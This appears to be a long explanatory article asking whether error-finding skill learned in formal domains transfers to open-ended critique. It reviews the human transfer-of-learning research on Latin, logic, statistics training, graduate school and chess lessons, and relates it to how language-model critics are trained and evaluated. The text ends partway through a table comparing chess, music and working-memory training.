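# Does critique skill transfer across domains? Evidence from the far transfer debate

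## What critique skill is and how transfer is measured

Transfer of learning is the effect that practice at one task has on performance at another. Psychologists have argued since 1901 about how far it extends, for example whether lessons in Latin or chess make children better at reasoning in general. The same question now applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to find errors in mathematics, computer code and planning puzzles, where a computer can check the result. People then use the same models to criticise essays, advice and research reports, which have no answer key.

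Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further, on a narrower set of examples) to find faulty steps in mathematical proofs. A city official then asks the model to draft a policy memo on reducing crime and criticise its own draft. The proof training might help, since both tasks involve checking whether each line of an argument follows from what came before. But to find the memo's faults, the model would also need to know how police forces count crimes and which studies of policing are reliable, and proofs don't contain that information.

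### The parts of a critique

Critiquing a piece of work means judging it by detecting, locating and explaining its errors. Correcting them is a separate step. In self-critique, a model critiques its own work.

In one faulty argument, a pupil solving 3(x − 2) = 12 writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets x = 14/3. In another, an essay on policing notes that cities with more police officers record more crime and concludes that hiring officers raises crime.

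| Step | Algebra | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Put 14/3 back into the equation: the left side comes to 8, not 12 | Notice that the conclusion claims more than the comparison supports |
| Locating | The line that expands the bracket | The move from "more police, more crime" to "police raise crime"; the figures themselves may be right |
| Explaining | The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket | Cities may hire officers because crime is high, and more officers may record more of the crime that occurs |
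| Correcting | 3x − 6 = 12, so x = 6 | Weaken the claim, or look for cities that hired officers for reasons unrelated to crime |

Anyone who can substitute a number can detect the error in the algebra without knowing what caused it. There is no such test for the essay, where nothing looks wrong until the reader thinks of another explanation for the same figures. The reader therefore detects the error and explains it at almost the same time.

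Experiments show that language models can often correct mistakes they fail to find. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, about 53% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location and had the model go back to it, the model repaired most kinds of faulty output and did little damage to sound output. Those models are long out of date, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating errors, even when given the reference solution.

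Correction can also be the weak point. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) built small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag likely arithmetic errors. Prompting the model to reconsider the flagged steps fixed at most 11.8% of the errors. How well a model corrects errors seems to depend a good deal on whether it redoes the step or is only asked to look at it again.

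A model may recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the written reasoning of several models and let them continue. On school-level word problems, DeepSeek models reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the slip in their reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered in 42.7%. The researchers interpret the silent recoveries as hidden detection, after checking that the pattern persisted on unpublished problems and when the model could no longer see the question. Silent detection is useless to the official with the memo because it yields no objection to act on. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separately scores whether a model turns back, admits the mistake, reasons correctly and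 ends with the right answer.

A critic needs a standard of correctness, knowledge of the subject, a habit of checking and a threshold for objecting.

A critic can check algebra against its own rules but must judge an essay by norms of evidence that competent readers only partly share. Standards cause difficulty even in grammar. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that models that translate competently perform near chance when judging whether a sentence is grammatically correct. This is probably partly because they learned from text as people write it, mistakes included, while the test applies the rules an educated native speaker would apply.

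Knowledge and habit are harder to tell apart. Without planted errors, the smallest DeepSeek model that Phan and colleagues tested made reasoning errors on 17.5% of the word problems, and it still reached the correct final answer in only about one in nine of those cases. They conclude that models rarely apply their critique ability to their ordinary reasoning. But a lack of knowledge could produce the same result, because a model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard, whereas most of the planted errors were in problems it could already solve.

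The threshold is how sure a critic must be before it objects. The models in *M-GATE* leaned towards acceptance and missed real errors more often than they raised false alarms (objections to correct work). Tyen and colleagues found the opposite problem as they moved from asking about a whole solution to asking for written reasoning about every step. Models then did considerably worse on solutions that contained no mistake. They suggest that each step judged is another chance for a false alarm. If a critic wrongly faults a sound step 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will find fault with a flawless ten-step solution about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

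The habit of checking seems the most likely part of critique skill to transfer from proofs to memos, and subject knowledge the least likely. The threshold for calling something a flaw may also transfer when it should not. One invalid step is enough to invalidate a proof, but most claims in a memo are only probable, and a critic that treats each of them as a flaw will make the serious objection hard to find among the trivial ones.

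### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one, while far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives switching from a Samsung phone to an iPhone as an example of near transfer, and names mathematics and Latin as fields different enough that transfer between them would be far.

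Everything then depends on what "resemble" means. The usual reference is a taxonomy by two psychologists. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress in a century of research on comparisons of "apples and oranges", and set out nine dimensions on which one case of transfer can differ from another. Three describe what the learner transfers:

- the skill itself, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle
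- the change in performance that the researcher measures, such as speed, accuracy or choice of approach
- the demand on memory, meaning how much the learner must recall without a prompt.

The other six describe the difference in context: knowledge domain, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose (an exam or a practical decision), social setting, and modality (such as writing or speech). A review for biology teachers, *Transfer*, gives the example of a student who takes introductory genetics and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's child will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain and the time are near, but the physical setting is far from the classroom and a conversation is far from an exam paper.

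When the proof critic reviews a memo, the transfer is far in knowledge domain. It is also far in purpose, since the official may act on the result. It is fairly near in modality because proofs and memos are both written text. Physical setting has no obvious counterpart for a model.

Topic alone is a poor guide to transfer distance. *Transfer* describes one experiment in which students applied what they had learned about bat wings to aircraft, and another in which students failed to transfer learning from one idea to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review counts the textbook case as farther because its ideas were less related.

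According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci expected transfer to be most likely when the learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, when both tasks make similar demands, and when the new task requires little recall. A model trained to critique proofs meets the first condition only if it learned something like "check that each claim follows from the evidence given for it", rather than a long list of typical algebra slips. Explicitly telling the model to check the memo for unsupported claims would reduce how much it must recall, so it can look better or worse at transfer depending on the prompt.

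Two other problems are often mistaken for failed transfer. The first is failure to learn the original task. In *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2013) taught 178 people a probability problem and found that nearly 11% could not solve that same problem afterwards, so their results on new problems could not be used to measure transfer. The second is negative transfer, where people apply the lesson where it does not fit, such as multiplying probabilities in a problem that calls for something else. Dinsmore and colleagues argue that learners must also know when not to apply what they have learned. Critics therefore need to be tested on sound memos as well as faulty ones.

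Researchers still do not agree on where near transfer ends and far transfer begins. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, note that "context" means the physical surroundings in memory research and the similarity of mental operations in educational training. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reports no known official method for classifying a test as near or far. The classification also depends on whose sense of similarity is used, since experts and learners group problems differently, as The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* points out. A model may not group tasks the way a psychologist does. The framework *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) nevertheless applies the human taxonomy to AI systems. It proposes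 measuring how steeply performance falls as the distance grows, which at least avoids having to draw a line between near and far.

### Distance in subject and distance in checking

Two tasks can differ in what they are about, and they can differ in how anyone establishes that an answer is right. The two are easy to confuse. A multiple-choice question on contract law is a long way from algebra in subject matter, but it has one correct option and a key, exactly as an algebra exercise does. For a critic trained on algebra, the combinations look like this:

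| | Answers checked against a key or test | No key or test |
|---|---|---|
| **Same subject** | Finding the wrong line in a new equation | Judging whether a proof is clear enough for beginners |
| **Different subject** | Finding the wrong option in a law exam | Criticising a policy memo |

Formal domains are fields in which a rule, test or proof settles the answer. Open-ended domains include essays, advice and policy analysis. If a critic trained on mathematics improves on law and medicine exams, its skill has transferred across subjects. That result does not show whether the critic has also improved at judging legal advice, because legal advice does not come with a standard of correctness as an exam does.

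Psychologists have paid less attention to differences in how two tasks' answers can be checked, perhaps because a human examiner can usually mark both. The study *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* treats a change of test format, such as between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, as near transfer. That makes sense in a course where the teacher knows the answers to both kinds of question, but much less sense for the memo, where even specialists may disagree about which criticisms are correct.

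Shared vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes experts who apply their usual reasoning to another field because it looks like their own. The field uses familiar terms but has different causes and feedback. For example, proofs and memos both contain assumptions, evidence and the word "therefore". In a proof, "therefore" means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, while in a memo it usually means that the conclusion is a reasonable bet.

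### Effect sizes and control groups

Studies of transfer report an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations:

d = (mean of trained group − mean of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, so dividing by it makes results from tests with different scales comparable. The version called g includes a slight correction for small samples.

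The result of a transfer study depends heavily on what the comparison group did. A passive control group gets no activity, while an active control group gets a different activity of equal length and appeal. Suppose a school runs a ten-week course on finding errors in proofs and then tests whether pupils got better at finding errors in essays. All groups start with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10.

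| Group | Score afterwards | Effect size of the course against this group |
|---|---|---|
| Proof course | 56 | |
| No course (passive) | 52 | (56 − 52) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Astronomy club (active) | 55 | (56 − 55) ÷ 10 = 0.1 |

The passive group gained two points from taking the test a second time. The astronomy club gained three more, although nobody there looked at a proof or an essay. Like the pupils on the proof course, its members had a new activity, an attentive teacher and perhaps the expectation of doing better. A study that compared the course with only the passive group would attribute any gain from these factors to the course's content.

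Sala and Gobet found the same pattern when they pooled studies of whether music lessons improve children's thinking and school results. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations against passive controls. It was 0.03 against active controls, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no effect. Active controls can also make an effect look too small if the substitute activity builds the tested skill, which is why a debating club would have been a poor choice for the school in the example.

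This kind of pooling is called meta-analysis. It statistically combines all the available studies on a topic, which gives a steadier estimate than any one of them. Barnett and Ceci object that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is "misguided", because the studies differ on so many dimensions. Their objection is strongest for questions about a particular pair of tasks, because the average can be near zero even if transfer occurs between a few pairs. The average is still informative about broad claims, such as that music lessons make children cleverer.

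### How developers train critics

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as proofs with the faulty step marked.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. Critics can also be trained with verifiable rewards if someone has recorded where the error is and a program checks whether the critic names that step.

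A memo has no answer key to compare it with, so developers can instead use a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences, often people's choices between pairs of answers. It scores a whole answer by predicting how much people would prefer it, and people sometimes prefer a confident, well-written answer that contains a mistake.

A critic is a model trained or prompted to produce written critiques or correctness scores. Process reward models, for example, produce only scores, one for each step of a written solution.

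A model can use self-critique to revise a draft before the user sees it, to pick the draft it rates highest from several, or to warn a human reviewer about weak passages. Tyen and colleagues noted that early attempts at revision had shown promise for style and quality, but that attempts to fix reasoning often turned correct answers into incorrect ones. Checking also matters when a model spends longer on a hard problem. Phan and colleagues isolated a pattern of internal activity associated with recovery from errors. When they amplified it, models recognised more mistakes and gained more from the extra reasoning.

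Developers can also use a model's judgments of its own answers as training rewards. If the model overlooks weak causal claims, it will reward memos that contain them, and the next version will make more such claims.

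## Latin, logic and statistics: does formal training spread?

Formal discipline is the doctrine that studying an abstract subject strengthens the mind in general. On this view, a pupil who has studied Latin grammar or Euclid's geometry will later reason better about business or politics, even after forgetting the subject itself. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces the idea to Plato, who wanted the leading men of the state to study arithmetic because he thought it made even dull people quicker. Roman thinkers added grammar, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek. European schools kept that curriculum for several hundred years.

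Pupils who take Latin tend to do well, but abler pupils may choose it, and schools that offer it may have higher standards in everything. In 1982 *The New York Times* printed an article urging high schools to teach Latin and Greek because pupils who had taken them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a university admission test. That gap could reflect self-selection, a problem that arises whenever researchers compare people by the subjects they chose and that affects several of the studies below.

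### Estimating areas

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports the experiments that did most to discredit the doctrine. Participants estimated the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes in square centimetres, with three squares of known size for comparison. They then practised on rectangles of between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they retook the original test without feedback.

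The averages over the six people whose results appear in the paper, rounded to whole square centimetres, are:

| Test shapes | Average error before practice | Average error after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles of the practised proportions | 14 | 7 |
| Other shapes of similar size | 18 | 14 |

The error halved on rectangles and fell by about a fifth on the other shapes, where two of the six people got worse. Even the smaller drop may overstate the transfer, since there was no comparison group and some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice.

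Accuracy depended on feedback as well as shape. By the end of practice, the average error on rectangles of the sizes used in the test was about 2 square centimetres. When the feedback stopped, it rose to about 7. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that estimating an area with feedback on the size of each error is largely a different ability from estimating it without feedback. This should concern developers who train a critic against an answer key and then use it where no key exists, although the result comes from very few people.

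The skill was uneven even within the practised range. One person's typical error was 6.2 at 41 square centimetres and 3.1 at 42. Each figure came from only ten guesses, but there were more jumps of this kind than chance would produce. People seemed to have learned particular areas rather than a general sense of size.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from this that practice at one task improves another only as far as the two share components, which they called identical elements. Addition helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. The person whose error on the other shapes fell furthest, from 28 to 5, had noticed a consistent bias in the practice guesses and kept correcting for it. That habit was useful for any shape, so the researchers counted it as an identical element.

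Thorndike's theory of identical elements is harder to refute than it looks. He counted ideas about method and general principles as elements, so a proof and a policy memo could share the element "ask whether the conclusion follows". The theory also gives no procedure for listing the elements in advance, so a researcher who finds transfer can always name a shared element afterwards.

### Spotting errors and studying school subjects

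Some early studies used tasks similar to critique. Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and after on other marking tasks. They also cited unpublished work by Naomi Norsworthy, in which people who noticed misspelled words accurately were no more accurate at multiplication. Accuracy at marking misspellings had little or no connection even with accuracy at marking words that contained particular letters. These tests did not detect a general talent for noticing things on a page.

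Practice at spotting one thing can also make it harder to spot another, because people have to stop looking for the first in order to look for the second. In 1909 the psychologist Linus Kline had people practise crossing out the letters *e* and *t*, then tested them on crossing out nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They improved less than people who had not practised.

In a 1924 study, Thorndike gave more than 8,000 high-school pupils a test of general thinking at the beginning and end of a year and compared their gains by the subjects they had taken. A later study added 5,000 pupils. He adjusted for the pupils' initial ability and estimated how many points each subject contributed relative to the others. Averaged over the two studies, the figures were 3.0 for algebra, geometry and trigonometry, 0.8 for Latin and French, 0.8 for physical training and −0.5 for dramatic art.

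Latin improved general thinking only as much as gymnastics did. Mathematics improved it somewhat more, but the differences between subjects were small compared with the effect of pupils' existing ability, since those who started with the highest scores gained most whatever they studied. Thorndike suggested that Latin had gained its reputation because good thinkers used to take it, and that physics would now gain the same reputation because good thinkers were taking it.

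These results are strong evidence against the idea that training strengthens the mind in general, but weaker evidence against the transfer of a particular rule, because a broad test of thinking might contain only one or two questions where that rule applies.

### Knowing a principle and noticing that it applies

Charles Judd, an educational psychologist, thought Thorndike had paid too little attention to whether learners understood what they were doing. In an experiment he published in 1908, boys threw darts at an underwater target. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. One group had learned the principle of refraction and the other had not.

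With the target 12 inches down, the two groups learned equally slowly. Judd then raised it to 4 inches, which changed the correction the boys had to make. Those who knew the principle adjusted quickly, while the others had to start almost from the beginning. The explanation helped the boys adapt to the new depth, though it had not replaced practice. Judd gave few figures, and researchers who repeated the experiment with air rifles in 1941 found a smaller advantage. The experiment also tested only near transfer, since the task was the same at both depths.

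People who understand a method may still fail to use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in experiments published in 1980 and 1983, using a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, and a weaker ray will harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

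Before they saw the puzzle, some students read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so the general divides the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The results were roughly as follows:

| What the students had | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 10% |
| The story, then the puzzle | 30% |
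| The story, the puzzle and a hint to use the story | 75% |

The hint contained no information about tumours or rays. Roughly four in ten students did not think of the general's method themselves minutes after reading it, but could apply it after the hint. More students made the connection unaided when they had first compared two stories with the same solution and described what they had in common.

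### A logic course and four cards

Logic, more than any other subject, ought to train people to evaluate arguments. Psychologists have often tested this with the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back" is true.

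The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. Most people choose wrongly, usually by leaving out the 7. The task is a small exercise in critique, since people have to work out which evidence could prove a claim false.

Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver reported in 1986 that a semester's course in logic barely helped students solve these card problems. Their scores rose by about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, even though they had spent months on the relevant rule. Lehman and colleagues recount that an intensive session on the rules for "if" statements did not help either.

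People find the same problem much easier in other forms. Lehman and colleagues used a version in which a health official at Manila airport must check that every passenger entering the country has been inoculated against cholera. Each passenger's form shows "entering" or "transit" on one side and a list of inoculations on the other. The official needs to turn over the form marked "entering" and the one that lists no cholera inoculation, which correspond to the A and the 7.

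Familiarity with airports is only part of the explanation. In an earlier experiment, Cheng and Holyoak used a rule with almost no content, which said that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 60% of people solved it, compared with 20% for Wason's cards. The researchers concluded that people reason with "pragmatic schemas", abstract rules for common situations such as permissions, obligations and causes. When Cheng and her colleagues briefly taught students about obligations, the students did better on selection problems about new topics, but mostly on those they could read as being about obligations.

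### Twenty-five minutes on sample size

The best evidence for transfer concerns the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample is a better guide to a population than a small one. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports four experiments on whether people who learn this principle use it outside statistics.

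Many of the test questions asked for a critique. In one, a traveller called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which machine pays better. People had to comment on Keith's reasoning in their own words. A good answer pointed out that Keith's conclusion rested on far fewer plays than the old man's.

The first experiment randomly assigned 347 adults and high-school pupils to five groups. One group read an explanation of the principle and watched the experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn. Another worked through three examples, a third did both, and a fourth read only a one-sentence definition. The control group had no training. Raters who did not know which group an answer came from judged whether it used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well. The last column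 is the product of the two shares.

| Group | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well | Good statistical answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Both | 64% | 71% | 46% |

About 25 minutes of training doubled the share of good answers. The training examples all concerned things people can measure objectively, such as sporting results, but the gains were just as large on problems about lotteries and matters of taste, such as choosing a college. In a second experiment with 166 undergraduates, those who trained on one type of problem again did no better on that type than on the others.

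Random assignment rules out self-selection here, but two features of the design made transfer easier. The test came straight after the lesson, and the booklet gave trained participants the same kind of hint Gick and Holyoak used, telling them that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The hint cannot explain the whole effect, because the group that read the definition was also encouraged to use the principle and gained almost nothing. But it may have helped participants who had just learned how to apply the principle.

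Fong and colleagues also checked for false alarms, meaning unjustified complaints about sample size. In one problem, a brewery foreman tests 300 cases of new bottles for jamming just after mechanics have tuned the bottling machine to run better than it has for years. The tuning makes the test unfair, but the sample is large enough. Of the seven problems where a complaint about sample size would be wrong, three produced almost no false alarms, and one produced about 10% in trained and untrained groups alike. On the other three, about 16% of trained participants raised a false alarm, compared with 10% of the untrained, so the lesson made people slightly too ready to object. The false alarm counts don't show whether the lesson helped anyone notice the newly tuned machine.

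The fourth experiment took place outside the classroom and without the hint. Researchers telephoned 193 male students from an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, for what they said was a survey of opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A statistical answer is that the award goes to a player who has just had an exceptional year, and players tend not to repeat exceptional years. The share of students giving this kind of answer rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. On a question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%.

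The course had no effect on answers to two other questions. One was about tie-breakers in squash. The other, the question in the survey most like reviewing a research report, asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues could not explain the failure. Perhaps the rule the students had learned best, to be wary of small samples, was little help in criticising a study with a large sample.

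In 1991, Geoffrey Fong and Nisbett trained people on the law of large numbers with examples from one field, either sport or ability testing, and tested them on the same field or the other one. When tested immediately, people did equally well on both. Two weeks later, they did as well as before in the field they had trained on but significantly worse in the other, though still better than people without training. Transfer that looks complete on the day of training may therefore depend partly on having the rule fresh in mind, and many training studies test only on that day.

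### Two years of graduate school

A graduate programme lasts long enough for students to use the rules it teaches hundreds of times. In 1983, Lehman and colleagues tested first-year students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They retested 77 of the law students, 87 in medicine, 24 in psychology and 18 in chemistry at the start of their third year. They also compared the first-years with students already in their third year.

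One of their questions resembles the official's memo on crime. A mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students choose which of four facts would most weaken this defence. The best answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar neighbouring cities. Another option, that residents report more crime to a survey than appears in police records, has no bearing on whether the chief caused the fall, though it sounds damaging. To answer correctly, a student has to see that the mayor's claim needs a comparison.

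Psychology students improved greatly on questions about statistics and research methods, medical students improved substantially, and law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. This fits what the programmes teach. Psychologists learn about control groups, and medical students learn about the error rates of diagnostic tests, while early training in chemistry deals mostly with causes that always produce their effects. All four groups gained slightly on a test of verbal reasoning, so the differences did not come from some students improving more in general reasoning. They did not come from taking the test twice either, since a separate group of 129 medical students showed no gain when they repeated it after six weeks.

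The results for "if" statements, which included the selection task, are less certain. Law, medical and psychology students who took the test twice improved significantly and chemistry students did not, but the difference between the programmes was too small to rule out chance. With 18 chemistry students, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in that group.

The researchers then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. These are the percentages of correct answers, adjusted for scores on the graduate admission test:

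| Students | Statistics and methods, first year | Statistics and methods, third year | "If" statements, first year | "If" statements, third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 41 | 64 | 33 | 52 |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47 | 36 | 53 | 36 |
| Chemistry | 29 | 34 | 39 | 31 |

Lehman and colleagues suggest that both kinds of psychologist learn the rules formally, but that those who study personality or social behaviour also apply them every day to ordinary human events. If they are right, varied use of a rule matters as much as knowing it, which would be important for anyone designing a training programme. But the evidence from the natural-science branches comes from only eight first-year and nine third-year students, and the researchers warn that these numbers are small. They also separated the branches only after noticing that the overall effect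 was smaller than at Michigan.

### School mathematics and the missing inference

Mathematics has the longest-standing claim to train reasoning, and it is also closest to what many critic models are trained on. In a study published in 2013, Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis followed students in England for a year after compulsory mathematics ended. Some had chosen to continue with mathematics, and the others were studying English literature. Both groups judged inferences from "if" statements at the beginning and end of the year.

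Take the statement "if it rained last night, the pavement is wet". Four inferences are possible:

| One learns that | and infers that | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| It rained | The pavement is wet | Yes |
| It did not rain | The pavement is dry | No, somebody may have used a hose |
| The pavement is wet | It rained | No, for the same reason |
| The pavement is dry | It did not rain | Yes |

The mathematics students changed more than the literature students, although nobody had taught them conditional logic. This is some evidence for formal discipline. But the mathematics students moved towards a reading in which the statement doesn't apply to nights without rain. People who read it this way correctly reject the two invalid inferences, but they also tend to reject the last one, which is valid.

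Critics use the last inference to refute claims. For example, if hiring police officers raised crime, crime should have gone up in cities that hired officers for reasons unrelated to crime. It did not, so the claim is wrong. A year of mathematics seems to have made students more careful about what they accepted without making them better at this kind of refutation. The students had also chosen mathematics, so the study cannot rule out that they would have developed the same way anyway.

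### How much of the sceptics' case survives

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1980 that problem-solving skills are "in general, idiosyncratic to the task", as quoted in *Education and a Civil Society*. Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987), in *Teaching reasoning*, called this pessimism mistaken and argued that even brief formal training in rules of inference can improve everyday reasoning. Lehman and colleagues went further, declaring that a version of formal discipline was correct.

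They have a good case against Newell's position. If somebody learns about sample size from an urn of gumballs and then uses the idea to criticise a gambler, they have applied a rule to a new subject. But the version of formal discipline they defend is much narrower than the old one. The rules that transferred concerned samples, comparison groups, causes and obligations, and Lehman and colleagues think people already have a rough grasp of such rules from daily life. Fong and colleagues add that brief training may work only on problems that some untrained people can already solve. Thorndike could have accepted most of this by calling the law of large numbers an identical element.

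The tests were far from the lessons in topic but close to them in other ways. The researchers wrote each question around a particular rule, with a particular answer in mind, and when people answered in their own words, the raters looked for that rule. A real memo may contain six kinds of weakness, possibly none that the reader has studied. Choosing which rule to apply is a large part of reviewing it, and Gick and Holyoak found that this was where people failed.

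Self-selection weakens the evidence on long training, which would otherwise be the most valuable. Fong and colleagues assigned people to training at random, but that training lasted less than half an hour. The studies of months or years of education followed people who had chosen their own subjects. Lehman and colleagues tested the same students twice, so the gains they found can't be explained by psychology students being better at statistics to begin with. But people who choose psychology may be readier to learn statistical reasoning, and the training might have helped less if students had been assigned to it.

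If models learn in a similar way, which is uncertain, then what a critic practises matters more than how rigorous the practice is. A critic trained on proofs would roughly resemble Cheng's logic students. It would have a precise command of valid inference but little experience of judging whether a 12% drop in crime is large. Training it to ask what happened in the neighbouring cities would probably help it assess the memo more than training on proofs would.

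## Chess lessons and school performance

Chess players constantly criticise their own ideas. Before moving a knight, a careful player asks how the opponent could reply and whether the knight is shielding the queen. A careful writer similarly asks what else could explain the figures in a memo. Chess is also a formal domain, and a good opponent soon exploits a mistake. If practice at finding errors in one field helps people find them in others, chess lessons are a sensible place to look for the effect.

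Benjamin Franklin argued in his 1786 essay "The Morals of Chess" that the game teaches foresight, caution and the habit of surveying the whole board. Islam, Lee and Nicholas (2019), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*, cite the essay and note that Armenia and Poland have made chess compulsory in primary schools. Modern advocates usually argue that chess strengthens general abilities such as attention and reasoning, which then help with other subjects. Supporters of the doctrine of formal discipline made the same argument for Latin.

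### Why strong players do well on intelligence tests

*Checking the "Academic Selection" argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies that compared chess players with other people and found that the players were about half a standard deviation ahead on skills such as planning and reasoning. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones, but the relationship is weak. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 between chess skill and four abilities, including short-term memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A correlation of 0.24 means that the ability and chess skill share only about 6% of their variation (0.24²).

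Chess may make people cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take it up and keep playing. Suppose a hundred children join a school chess club. Those who find it easy to think several moves ahead win more games and stay, while many of the others leave. Three years later, the remaining members will do better than average on reasoning tests, even if the club taught them only chess. The best players will probably also have the highest scores.

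This is the self-selection problem that made Latin look effective. To avoid it, researchers have to give chess lessons to children who did not ask for them and compare those children with similar ones who had no lessons.

### What chess experts learn

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about two dozen pieces on the board, the master placed around 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player placed 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered only a few pieces.

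A master with an exceptional general memory would have done better on the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a king behind three pawns, and remembered each group as a single item. They called these groups chunks. Sala and Gobet estimate that an expert knows tens of thousands of them.

Fernand Gobet and Simon later reviewed a larger set of experiments and found that strong players keep a small advantage on random positions. This fits the theory of chunks quite well, because a random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and somebody who knows more groups will recognise more of them. The advantage is in memory for chess pieces and does not seem to extend much further. Islam and colleagues cite studies in which chess players' memory for positions did not carry over to strings of digits, their visual skill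 did not help them remember shapes, and their skill at planning chess moves did not help them with the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning.

Even within chess, skill transfers only partly. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, cite research in which players who specialised in one set of opening moves could apply only part of their skill to another set. They compare this with medicine, where expertise transfers only partly between cardiology and neurology.

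If chunks also guide the choice of moves, a master often notices a blunder because the position resembles others in which the same move lost. Remembering those positions doesn't help the master find a weak causal claim in a memo on policing. The habit of looking for the best reply to one's own idea might help more. But Chase and Simon measured what people remembered, not how often they checked their work, so we can't tell from their experiments whether that habit transfers.

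### Pooling the studies of chess lessons

Early studies of chess in schools looked encouraging. Sala and Gobet's *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016) combined 24 studies covering 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. Longer courses tended to have larger effects. Their summary on the chess news site ChessBase, *Chess instruction in schools* (2016), gave an average of 0.43 for courses of more than 25 hours, about the same as the 0.40 they took as typical of educational programmes.

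They also warned that hardly any of the studies had an active control group. The following year they set the chess results beside those for music lessons and for working-memory training, in which people practise holding and updating information in mind. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Training | All studies | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported separately | 0.10 (one study) |
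| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
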